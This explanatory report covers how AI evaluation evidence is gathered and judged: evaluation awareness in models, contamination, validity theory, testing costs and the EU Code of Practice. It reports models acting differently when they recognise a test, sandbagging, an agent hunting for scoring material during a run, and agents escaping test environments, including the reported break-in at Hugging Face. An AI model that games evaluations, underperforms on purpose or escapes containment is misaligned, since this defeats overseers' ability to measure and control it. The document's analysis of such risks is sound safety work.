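Several studies suggest that training increases test awareness. In Heidari and colleagues' experiment, 0.9% of responses from the base version of Olmo3-32B showed some sign of it, compared with 6.1% from the final version. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) also found a substantial rise in the OLMo 3 models after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and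 Nitishinskaya, 2026) studied a similar rise in reasoning about grading and oversight during training meant to improve capabilities.

Developers have also reported signs of test awareness in their own models. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's system card (the safety report that accompanies a release) as stating that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of awareness than GPT-6 Astra. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi finds much higher awareness in Google's report on that model, with mixed evidence about how much it affected the results. Heidari and colleagues cite a 2026 case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

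### Whether awareness changes behaviour

Researchers disagree about how much verbalised awareness matters. Models that mention a test tend to refuse harmful requests more often, but the same prompts could be causing both reactions. Some researchers have therefore changed a model's internal states to reduce its awareness, and found that it refused less often. However, the change might have affected refusal directly rather than by reducing awareness.

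Feng and colleagues tried to separate these effects in the model QwQ-32B. They identified neurons whose activity changed when the model wrote about being tested, and fixed that activity at its average over the rest of the model's reasoning. The model almost stopped mentioning tests, but it also refused fewer harmful requests, even in cases where it would not have mentioned a test without the change. The loss of the written remarks explained only 4% to 10% of the fall in refusals. Preserving the part of the neurons' output that promotes refusal restored about half of the lost refusals.

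In this model, then, writing "this looks like a test" had little influence on the decision to refuse, but some of the same neurons contributed to both. If evaluators suppress test awareness and see fewer refusals, they may have weakened the model's tendency to refuse rather than revealed how it behaves in real use.

Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI compared how six models behaved in a test of whether agents respect warnings and in similar cases from real programming work. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the models mentioned being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. They respected warnings 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points *less* often in the test than in the real cases.

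The models' beliefs about the test's purpose seem to have affected how often they succeeded. They succeeded in 61.3% of the attempts in which they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings. When they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, they succeeded in 22.8%, perhaps because they mistook the warning for an attack. The researchers did not assign these guesses at random, so the attempts may have differed in other ways. The test cases also matched real ones only approximately.

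Even so, the test was useful for comparing models. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, models that did better on it tended to do better in real use. As with contamination, a score can be a wrong estimate of how a model will perform and still help rank it against others.

### Which evidence each remedy protects

Keeping test questions private makes a correct answer better evidence of ability, because developers cannot train on questions they have never received. This protection is incomplete, because testing a commercial model usually means sending the questions to its developer. Zhang and colleagues kept a few extra problems out of GSM1k in case the main set leaked that way. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) identifies at least five kinds of contamination and argues that a private test set addresses only one. Some contamination happens during the run, so nobody can rule it out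 when a benchmark is released. For example, an agent with network access may look for material about the scoring while it works, as METR reported in August 2026.

Fresh items give similar protection without permanent secrecy, but only for models whose training data predates them. As *EvalSafetyGap* points out, evaluators must keep replacing the items, and each new set has to be as hard as the last if they want to compare scores over time. Template-generated items take less work to produce, but a model can still learn the template. For tests like those in the life-science audit, the outcomes must be new as well as the questions. A question about a clinical trial that finishes after a model's training gives better evidence of the model's ability to predict outcomes than a new question about a trial from 2015.

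A model may recognise a test question as a test even if the question is secret or new, because secrecy and newness don't make a question look like real use. More realistic tests are meant to protect the behavioural evidence. In OpenAI's Deployment Simulation method, researchers take real conversations with an earlier model, remove identifying details and have the new model write the next response. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that a model recognised standard safety tests 98.9% to 100% of the time when asked. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* reports that awareness of being tested was about as common in the simulation as in real use.

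The method was also better at predicting whether a type of misbehaviour would become more or less common from one GPT-5 model to another. Where the frequency changed significantly, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for standard tests. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions before they could see data from real use, so they could not adjust them to fit. However, the simulation starts from conversations that already include the earlier model's replies, so it cannot show where the new model might have taken those conversations from the beginning.

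Realistic tests are harder to build for agents, which need working tools as well as a believable request. OpenAI uses another AI model to imitate the tools' responses, and acknowledges that inconsistencies in them can reveal the simulation. It also warns that a test that seems realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, has built software that simulates realistic settings for agents, but a convincing setting, such as a detailed copy of a company's email system, may not be enough to make a strange request believable. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that awareness depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the scenario was.

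Realistic tests also need protection from leaks, because a model can recognise a test that appeared in its training data. In the 2025 study of transcripts, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified some benchmarks by name, including SWE-bench and MMLU. Keeping a realistic scenario private protects both kinds of evidence, because later models can't memorise the expected answer or recognise the scenario from a published copy.

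## What each kind of evidence costs and which claims it supports

Even if the chemistry team has a correct answer key, keeps its questions secret and sees no sign that the system recognised the test, the 75% score could be good evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another. Specialists in educational testing therefore judge the validity of each use of a score rather than of the test itself. *Evidence for Test Validation* (Sireci and Benítez, 2023) defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a proposed interpretation and use of the scores. The definition comes from *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, a handbook that three American professional associations, AERA, APA and NCME, have published together since 1966.

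### Five sources of validity evidence

The *Standards* list five sources of evidence. The table applies them to the chemistry test.

| Source | Question for the chemistry test | Typical evidence | When it can first exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Do the questions represent undergraduate chemistry? | Experts' ratings of each question against a syllabus | Before any system answers |
| Response processes | Do systems use chemistry to reach their answers? | Transcripts, and experiments that hide or change part of a question | After a system answers |
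| Internal structure | Do the items measure one ability or several? | Response data from many systems | After many systems answer |
| Relations to other variables | Do the scores go with other measures of chemistry? | The same systems' results on those measures | After many systems take both |
| Consequences | What happens when people act on the scores? | Records of decisions and their results | After people use the scores |

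Content evidence is the only kind that developers can gather while a test is still in development. In one example from Sireci and Benítez, reading teachers rated how well each item in a test for adult learners measured its objective, on a scale from 1 to 6. They did not need any learners' answers to do this. About 73% of the items had a median rating of at least 4, and the rest needed revision or removal.

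Evidence about internal structure and relations to other variables requires answers from some systems, but not necessarily from the one being evaluated. As with difficulty estimates, the team can use earlier models' results, although these may be a poor guide if the new model is very different.

Researchers often study people's response processes by interviewing them. Sireci and Benítez describe a survey question about the importance of family. Spanish participants took "family" to include distant relatives, while Dutch participants mostly took it to mean their household, so the two groups' ratings were not comparable. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) similarly requires that the mechanisms behind a language model's outputs match the processes that the interpretation assumes. For example, interpreting a chemistry score as a sign of understanding assumes that the system did not simply recall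 the letters in the answer key. A model's account of its own reasoning is weak evidence, so experiments such as hiding the names of genes are usually more informative.

To examine a test's internal structure, analysts look at which items systems tend to get right together. In their textbook *AI Measurement Science* (2025), Truong and Koyejo recommend comparing the main patterns in these correlations with those that random data of the same size would produce. A single score is reasonable if only one pattern stands out, but if two do, such as one for recall and one for calculation, the team should report two scores.

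A test's relations to other variables should be strong where theory predicts it and weaker elsewhere. When 178 adult learners took two sets of reading and mathematics tests, the two reading scores correlated at 0.73 and the two mathematics scores at 0.67, while correlations between reading and mathematics ranged from 0.45 to 0.50. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) looks for the same pattern among 56 AI benchmarks claimed to measure various capabilities and aspects of safety. Truong and Koyejo warn that a shared test format can produce a correlation by itself. If the chemistry team compares its test only with other multiple-choice tests, it cannot tell whether the scores correlate because the tests measure the same ability or because they all reward skill at multiple choice.

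Some testing specialists would leave consequences off the list because they think validity concerns only whether a test measures what it should. Sireci and Benítez include them because decisions based on scores affect people. Consequences can also change what a score means. Truong and Koyejo describe a safety benchmark that becomes a compliance requirement, so developers train for its items and don't address other risks. Scores then rise but become worse evidence that the models are safe.

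(*Measurement to Meaning* and Truong and Koyejo's textbook also use five categories, but not the same five. Theirs are content, criterion, construct, external and consequential validity.)

### What three claims need

The chemistry team might want to make any of three claims, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence about the test or task | Evidence from running the system | Evidence from the setting of use |
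|---|---|---|---|
| "This test covers undergraduate chemistry" | A syllabus, a map from questions to topics, and experts' ratings | None | None |
| "This system scores 75% on it" | The questions, answer key and scoring rule | Responses, with the system's version and settings | None |
| "This system can assist in a laboratory" | A list of laboratory tasks and a standard for acceptable help | Trials of the finished product with its tools | Observations of chemists using it, the errors they miss and the results |

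The first claim is about the test, so a system's score cannot establish it. The questions might cover the whole syllabus or leave out electrochemistry, whether every model scored 95% or 10%.

The second claim is narrow enough to hold despite most faults in the test. Even if the questions cover chemistry badly, the system still scored 75% under the team's key and scoring rule. *Measurement to Meaning* treats this as the easiest kind of claim because it claims only what was measured. The remaining questions are whether the items cover what the claim names and whether the result holds under other conditions.

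People rarely stop at the narrow claim. If the team says that the system would score about 75% on similar questions, it is making what Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, call a generalisation inference. They give three conditions that are enough to justify it:

- The test data are independent of the model, so the developer did not train on them.
- The items are independent random draws from one population of questions.
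- There are enough items for the score to be a good estimate.

With 200 items, sampling error alone leaves an interval of about 69% to 81%. These conditions still say nothing about laboratory work.

For the third claim, the team has to decide what "assist" means, since it could mean looking up boiling points, drafting a procedure or operating equipment. The team also needs a comparison, such as the same chemists working without the system. A good exam score is weak evidence here, and Truong and Koyejo show why with an example from medicine. A model that scores 95% on textbook questions may do much worse in a clinic, where questions are messier and important information may be ambiguous.

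*Measurement to Meaning* distinguishes a criterion, which people can observe directly, from a construct such as "chemical reasoning", which they have to infer. If exam scores reliably predicted a criterion, such as the share of procedures that a supervisor accepts, the team could use the exam without settling what chemical reasoning is. To check this, the team would need both exam scores and laboratory results for many systems. The relationship between the two would then be system-independent evidence about the next system, but it might not hold if that system had different tools or the laboratory did different work.

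### Paying once and paying for every system

System-independent and behaviour-dependent evidence differ in more than cost, although the cost difference explains much of how people use them.

| | System-independent evidence | Behaviour-dependent evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Mostly paid once, however many systems take the test | Paid again for each system, and for each extra attempt |
| Timing | Usually available before the system exists | Available once somebody can run the system |
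| Reuse | Works for later systems until the items leak or become too easy | Supports rescoring and comparisons with later systems |
| Comparability | Identical for every system that takes the same version | Comparable only if the settings match |
| Who can produce it | People who know the subject | People with access to the system |
| Ageing | Loses value as the subject, the available data and AI systems change | Loses relevance when the developer changes the system |

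In an invented example, a test costs \$200,000 to build and \$2,000 to run on each system. If *B* is the cost of building, *R* the cost of a run and *N* the number of systems, then

$$\text{cost per system} = \frac{B}{N} + R$$

Testing one system costs \$202,000, but testing fifty costs \$300,000 in total, or \$6,000 each. This gives evaluators a strong reason to reuse an existing benchmark even when it fits their claim badly, because the cost of a test written for one purpose and one system can't be spread across other systems.

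With more attempts at each item, running the test makes up a larger share of the total cost. If the test has 200 items, a \$2,000 run costs \$10 per trial. Ten attempts at each item then cost \$20,000 per system, and the average total cost per system across fifty systems rises to \$24,000, of which \$4,000 pays for building the test. An evaluation with cheap questions can therefore still be expensive when each trial involves an agent working for hours.

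Leaked questions also raise the average cost. If leaks force the team to rebuild the test after every ten systems, the average cost with one attempt per item is \$22,000 instead of \$6,000.

GDPval's 1,320 tasks needed at least 3,960 human reviews before OpenAI could use the full set. For behavioural evidence, Shi and colleagues ran 48 trials per task to compare models and harnesses. Checking an existing test can require both human review and trials. To audit SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI ran 32,000 trials of o3 and had engineers examine problems at least 828 times.

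Behaviour-dependent evidence can take less time to collect than the test takes to write. An expert may spend hours writing and checking a multiple-choice question that a model answers in seconds. The reverse is true when a one-line instruction gives an agent a day of work.

### Who can produce and compare the evidence

A chemistry lecturer with no access to an AI system can write a good test question or find a wrong answer in an answer key. Running a commercial model takes only an account and a budget, but outsiders usually cannot see its internal states or the records of how customers use it.

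Outsiders rarely repeat evaluation runs, even when they could. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one basic detail needed to reproduce the result was missing, such as a prompting or generation setting. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

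That last figure comes from the small minority of results with more than one reporter, so it may not hold for the rest. It does show that two organisations can use the same benchmark and produce scores that readers shouldn't compare. Reuel and colleagues propose a record that separates the benchmark's description, which does not depend on the model, from the details of each run, and links both to the score. Readers can then see whether two scores came from different test versions, different settings or only different models.

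Adding questions to a test also leaves gaps in the results of older models. Truong and Koyejo give the example of LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark that has grown over time. Its table of results for 72 models on 1,055 problems is only 88.8% full, because some older models were tested on versions with 713 or 880 problems. The new problems can be used in every future test, but older models have to be run again to get results on them, which is impossible if the developer has withdrawn the model.

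### How the evidence ages

A question can become less useful without anyone changing it. In *Large language model psychometrics*, Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) attribute this to contamination and the rapid progress of language models. Progress would have this effect even if no test ever leaked.

ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles from ARC Prize in which a solver has to work out a rule from a few examples, shows how quickly a benchmark can become less useful for telling systems apart. On the same puzzles, OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0% in May 2025 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% in July 2026.

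The Rasch model gives a rough idea of how much. Assume for simplicity that all the puzzles are equally difficult, and raise a system's ability by one unit:

| Score before the improvement | Score after it | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0% | 7.8% | 4.8 points |
| 50.0% | 73.1% | 23.1 points |
| 92.5% | 97.1% | 4.6 points |

The same improvement shows up about five times as clearly in the middle of the scale as at either end. By this estimate, ARC-AGI-2 was nearly as bad at separating systems around o3's level in 2025, when it was too hard, as it was around GPT-5.6 Sol's level in 2026, when it was too easy. A test that is very hard at launch may therefore measure leading systems well for only a short time.

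Faulty items also matter more on an easy test, as they did on GSM8K. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that current methods reach about 99.87% accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images used since the 1990s. That leaves only about 13 errors on its 10,000 test images.

An old test can still support a claim about whether a system meets a minimum standard. A test that leading models pass easily is no longer useful for comparing them, but it covers the same material as before, so it may show that a weaker system about to go into a product lacks an ability it needs.

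Behavioural evidence, such as GPT-5.6 Sol's score, describes the version and settings that produced it, so a changed model may need to be tested again. The puzzles and their solutions can be reused even if the model changes.

### Whether to start with the claim or with use

Validity-centred authors want evaluators to fix the claim before they collect evidence. Freiesleben and Zezulka set out four steps: state the intended inference, list the conditions under which it would be valid, gather evidence for and against each condition, and then narrow the inference to what the evidence supports. They write the relationship as

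$$M \wedge A \rightarrow I$$

where *M* is the measurement, *A* the additional assumptions and *I* the inference. For the claim about a laboratory, *M* is the 75% and nearly all the work lies in *A*.

Truong and Koyejo apply the same order to building a test. Designers first write down what the test should and should not measure, then specify the topics, difficulty levels and formats, then write the items, and only then try them on a sample of models. One argument for this order is that people who start with a score tend to defend it with whatever evidence is easiest to get, which Sireci and Benítez also mention. Another is that running a test cannot make up for content it lacks. If the chemistry test has no questions about handling solvents safely, testing a thousand models on it will not show which ones give safe advice.

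*Measurement to Meaning* also lets evaluators start from an existing result and look for a claim it supports, since nobody can build a new test for every claim. A high score on mathematical olympiad problems is weak evidence of human-level reasoning, but it may be reasonable evidence that a system can solve textbook problems in linear algebra. This approach is practical as long as people are willing to accept the smaller claim.

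The argument for considering the intended use first is that sound evidence about a test may have no bearing on the decision. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, identifies four things that a typical argument for deployment conflates: answers to benchmark questions, outputs of a finished product, work after human review, and the consequences of using that work. Good evidence about one is not automatically good evidence about the next. Reynolds cites companies that advertised their legal research tools as free of hallucinations because of how the tools were built. A later study, with methods fixed in advance, found hallucinations in more than 17% of queries.

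In an invented example, the chemistry system gets 25% of exam questions wrong, and a separate study finds that laboratory supervisors catch 90% of the errors in procedures written by students. Even if both results are sound, they can't be combined to show how much of the system's work would still be wrong after review, because the first study measured exam answers and the second measured procedures written by people. Multiplying the 25% error rate by the 10% of errors that supervisors miss gives 2.5%. If the system's errors are more fluent than the students' and supervisors catch only half of them, the figure would be 12.5% with the same error rate. The system's error rate for written procedures could also be quite different from 25%.

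A laboratory could test the system on a sample of its own work, with its own supervisors. Reynolds notes that a local study like this may bypass the benchmark altogether. Reynolds accepts the validity-centred premise that evidence has to fit a particular claim, but does not go further and claim that only behaviour in the setting of use can support a claim about deployment.

The main reply to the stricter view is that records of real use can also mislead. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue this using self-driving cars in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*. California has required companies to report how many miles their test vehicles drive and how often they leave automated mode, which is called a "disengagement". A lower disengagement rate does not show that a car is safer, because the companies chose different routes and testing strategies. Federal crash reports also leave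 out the amount of driving that produced the crashes.

Better data are possible but hard to obtain. One study compared 7.14 million miles of driverless Waymo trips with estimates for human drivers. The mileage supplied the missing denominator, but the comparison still depended on matching factors such as location and road type. It also relied on mileage records from the operator, which has an interest in the result. Lin and colleagues estimate that showing a difference in safety statistically would take hundreds of millions of miles of driving, because severe crashes are so rare.

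The same problem could arise in laboratories. Suppose chemists ask system A to plan syntheses and ask system B mostly for boiling points. If A makes 6 errors in 300 requests (2%) and B makes 20 in 4,000 (0.5%), the difference shows very little about which system is more reliable. A fair comparison requires someone to sort the requests by type and difficulty without regard to which system handled them, which is the same work that produces content evidence for an exam.

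Evidence from ordinary use also comes too late to inform the first decision to deploy. A supervised trial helps, because chemists can check every suggestion before they act on it. But its results apply to a laboratory where people check everything, and the error rate could rise once they stop.

As the stricter view holds, the claim about a laboratory needs observations from a laboratory. But those observations are not sufficient, because they mean little until somebody has specified which tasks, users and errors count.

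The exam can still save money by screening systems before a trial. If a laboratory trial costs \$50,000 per system, testing ten systems costs \$500,000. Giving all ten the exam for \$2,000 each, then running the trial on only the two with the highest scores, costs \$120,000. The saving is worthwhile only if systems that do badly on the exam would also have been poor assistants. The team could check this by including one low-scoring system in the trial, which would raise the total to \$170,000.

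## How the EU Code of Practice uses both kinds in risk assessment

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful AI models to evaluate those models and to assess and reduce large-scale risks. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out one way to meet these duties. It requires evidence from the model and evidence from elsewhere, but it doesn't divide the two by whether the evaluated system caused the information, as the causal definition does.

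### What the Code is and what signing means

Independent experts drafted the Code, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose AI models. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Safety and Security chapter is only for the few providers whose models carry "systemic risk" under the EU AI Act. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the threshold for systemic risk as training that uses more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations).

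Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies must comply with the Act whether or not they sign. Those that sign can show compliance by following the Code, which the Commission says will mean less paperwork and more legal certainty. Others have to show compliance in some other way. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) states that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so CSET goes too far in calling the benefit of signing a "presumption of conformity".

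The Commission lists 21 signatories of the whole Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta said in 2025 that it would not sign.

### Following one risk through the chapter

The chapter's commitments are divided into numbered Measures. Measure 2.1 requires a developer to identify the systemic risks from its model. The developer must always include four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. It therefore has to analyse cyber offence even if its model seems bad at hacking.

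Suppose a developer considers a scenario in which criminal groups use its new model to attack electricity companies and cause power cuts. Under Measure 3.1, it first gathers "model-independent information". The table lists the chapter's eight example methods, with an invented use of each.

| Method | Use in the power-cut scenario | Same if the developer had a different model? |
|---|---|---|
| Web searches | Reports of criminals using AI to break into networks | Yes, unless the reports concern this model |
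| Literature reviews | Research on the security of electricity companies | Yes |
| Market analyses | The hacking abilities of rival models | Yes, but the evidence depends on the rivals' behaviour |
| Reviews of training data | Signs that somebody has tampered with the data | No, unless both models use the same data |
| Incident records | The number and cost of past attacks | Yes, unless this model took part |
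| Forecasts of general trends | The future cost of computing power | Yes |
| Expert interviews or panels | Which stage of an attack demands the most skill | Yes |
| Public interviews and surveys | Which services people need most during a power cut | Yes |

Measure 3.2 then requires developers to evaluate the model and to use the information from Measure 3.1 when designing the evaluations. If experts say that most attackers fail at one stage, the developer should test whether the model helps with that stage. A human uplift study, which compares people working with and without the model, might show this, but a quiz on computer security would not.

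The developer must also try to bring out the model's full abilities. The Code of Practice requires elicitation at least as good as what people who might misuse the model could achieve, so a test with a simple prompt is not enough if those people could give the model better tools. Evaluators should have access to the version with the fewest safety restrictions where appropriate, and the developer must reduce the risk that the model deliberately does badly. The tests must also include open-ended exploration, since a fixed set of tasks can miss unexpected abilities.

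Under Measure 3.3, the developer models how the harm could come about, and under Measure 3.4 it estimates the probability and severity of that harm. The estimate can be a number, a range or a label such as "moderate". Here is an invented calculation:

| Quantity | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on electricity companies per year | 400 | Incident records |
| Attacks that cause a power cut without the model's help | 1% | Incident records |
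| Attacks in which criminals would use the model | 50% | Experts' judgement |
| Increase in the success rate with the model's help | 1.5 times | Uplift study |
| Damage per power cut | €20 million to €100 million | Incident records |

Without the model, the developer expects four power cuts a year. With it, 200 attacks succeed at the old rate of 1% and 200 at 1.5%, which gives

$$200 \times 0.01 + 200 \times 0.015 = 5$$

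The model therefore adds one power cut a year, or €20 million to €100 million of damage.

Weak evidence of either kind can make this estimate wrong. If the model triples the success rate but poor elicitation hid this, the model would add four power cuts. If companies conceal most attacks and the real number is 4,000, it would add ten, and further testing of the model would not reveal the mistake. The calculation also assumes that the uplift seen in a study carries over to real attacks, which is why the chapter requires evaluations to have external validity, meaning that their results are a reasonable guide to behaviour outside the test.

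The developer compares its findings with acceptance criteria it must set out in a company-wide framework. For cyber offence, Measure 4.1 requires risk tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for a hypothetical developer, suggests a tier for models that can solve, with 50% reliability, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Like METR's time horizon, this tier combines human completion times with the model's success rate. As CSET points out, setting tiers in advance stops developers from adjusting their tolerance just before a release, but they still choose how much risk to accept.

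Measure 3.5 adds monitoring after release. The developer might look for signs of its model's use in malware, study logs while protecting users' privacy, or pay people who report faults. The developer also has to give enough independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safety restrictions. If monitoring showed that criminals used the model in 80% of attacks instead of 50%, the estimate above would rise from 1 extra power cut a year to 1.6.

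### Where the Code's line differs from the causal one

Samwald and colleagues define model-independent information as information "not tied to a specific model" that can inform the assessment of several models. Their definition classifies evidence by how widely developers can use it, while the causal definition classifies it by origin. The two definitions usually classify evidence the same way, as with research on electricity companies.

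The EU Code of Practice calls reviews of training data "model-independent", although a model's training data, like its training compute, are facts about that model. One possible reason is that developers often train several models on much of the same data, so one review can inform several assessments. But a developer that trains its next model on new data cannot rely on the old review, while it can reuse most of the research on electricity companies. Calling both "model-independent" could make an outdated review look as reusable as that research.

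Market analyses cause a different problem, because rival models' results are system-independent here but still have the usual faults of AI tests. Suppose three rivals solve about 40% of the challenges in a hacking benchmark and the developer's model solves 42%. If a quarter of the challenges have broken scoring programs, all four scores are unreliable for the same reason, even though the market analysis and the evaluation appear to support each other. Evidence from past attacks would be a better check because it does not depend on that benchmark.

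The same event can also be different kinds of evidence for different companies. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) describes how hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during testing in 2026. For OpenAI, the attack is evidence about how its own models behave, while for other developers it is an entry in the incident records that Measure 3.1 covers.

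These differences have little effect on what a signatory must do, because it has to include both kinds of evidence in its risk estimate, whatever it calls them. They matter more to readers of the assessment, who will trust a market analysis too much if they take "model-independent" to mean "free of errors from testing AI systems".

### When evidence about one model reduces the testing of another

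Appendix 2.2 lets a developer rely partly on evidence about an earlier "safe reference model". For a given risk, a new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" if it meets three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different risk scenario.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible error and minor gains that do not materially raise the risk.
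- The developer knows of no other difference, such as weaker safety measures, that could materially raise the risk.

The reference model must either have completed the full assessment with an acceptable result or have been on the market before the Code came out. The developer must also know enough about how the model works and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

Independent evaluators do not need to test a new model that qualifies for that risk, either before or after release. The developer may also not have to make some regular updates to its risk report or publish a summary. It must still run its own evaluations, although the hypothetical company in METR's template could make them lighter.

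The main argument for the provision is that repeating every test can waste effort. If a company releases a smaller version of a model that outside experts tested last month, and the smaller version scores lower on every relevant benchmark, a second full test will probably reveal little. Those experts could instead test a model with new abilities. Their time may well be scarce, since the Code also allows for cases in which a developer looks for qualified outside evaluators and finds none.

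The main argument against it is that similar scores don't establish similar risk. Two models may solve the same hacking challenges, yet one may refuse criminals' requests far more often. The third condition covers such differences only if the developer knows about them, and outside testing is one way to find them. A new model would also qualify more easily if it deliberately did badly on the benchmarks, or if contamination had inflated its reference model's score.

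Small differences are also hard to detect. If two models each score about 75% on separate sets of 200 questions, the standard error of the difference is over four percentage points, so evaluators could easily mistake a real gap of five points for noise. Using the same questions for both models usually reduces the error. The appendix requires a "sufficiently wide" safety margin but does not give a figure. It also does not expressly prevent each new model from becoming the reference for the next. Four successive gains of one point, each judged minor, would leave the last model four points above the original.

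The developer of a qualifying model does not have to publish a summary, so outsiders would have trouble checking the developer's claim. CSET criticises the Code's limited publication rules for reducing public scrutiny. The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, still receives the developer's justification. If the reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

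The provision is therefore most convincing for a smaller or more restricted version of a recently tested model, and much less so when a new training method could have changed behaviour without changing benchmark scores.

### What a developer has to write down

Developers describe their general method in a framework and their findings about a particular model in a Model Report. METR's template for a framework separates the two kinds of evidence. One part, headed "Model-independent information", lists nearly the same eight methods as the Code. The next, "Model evaluations", lists suggested tests for each risk, such as Cybench for cyber offence, and includes a warning that benchmark scores don't map clearly to real-world harm. A later part combines both kinds with risk scenarios, but leaves the amount of damage as a placeholder, "$X billion".

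That blank is reasonable in a template, but a framework can establish little by itself. If it only promises a review of incident records, for example, readers can't know how many attacks the developer found or how it used the number. The Model Report must contain more, including all evaluation results relevant to the risk, how the developer scored the tests and elicited the model's abilities, and how scores compare with human baselines where these apply.

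The report must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These can help the AI Office see what a test involved, but they are too few to check a success rate. If none of five independent samples shows a successful attack, the true success rate could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. The AI Office can ask for a larger sample.

### Enforcement since August 2026

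The obligations for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the AI Office gained the power to enforce them a year later. Models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the AI Office can request documents, run its own evaluations, demand corrections and issue fines. These fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

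The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mätzler gives the date as 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while Mondaq gives 29 August. One set of requests covered safety, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data.

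On 6 November, the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their agents had escaped test environments. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques* reports that the Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, which had happened in Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said that the companies had filed incident reports but that the Commission still lacked a complete picture. It had learned of some cases from the press, and the companies were sometimes unaware of what their agents were doing. Monitoring under Measure 3.5 can't provide evidence of what an agent does if nobody notices it.

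Reports differ on whether the Commission has done more than ask questions. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report from October that the AI Office was investigating both companies, and adds that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches. According to ECO, however, Virkkunen said in November that investigations were a possible later step. Cyprus News Agency's *Στο μικροσκόπιο ερευνών Κομισιόν οι Anthropic και OpenAI* (2026) cited a Bloomberg report on 4 December that the companies were expected to face investigations, which suggests that formal proceedings had not yet begun.

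*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers argue that the most demanding obligations depend on companies' own declarations. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and evaluation results. An outsider can already check much of a developer's literature review or its figures for past attacks, but checking its evaluation results requires access to the tested version of the model.
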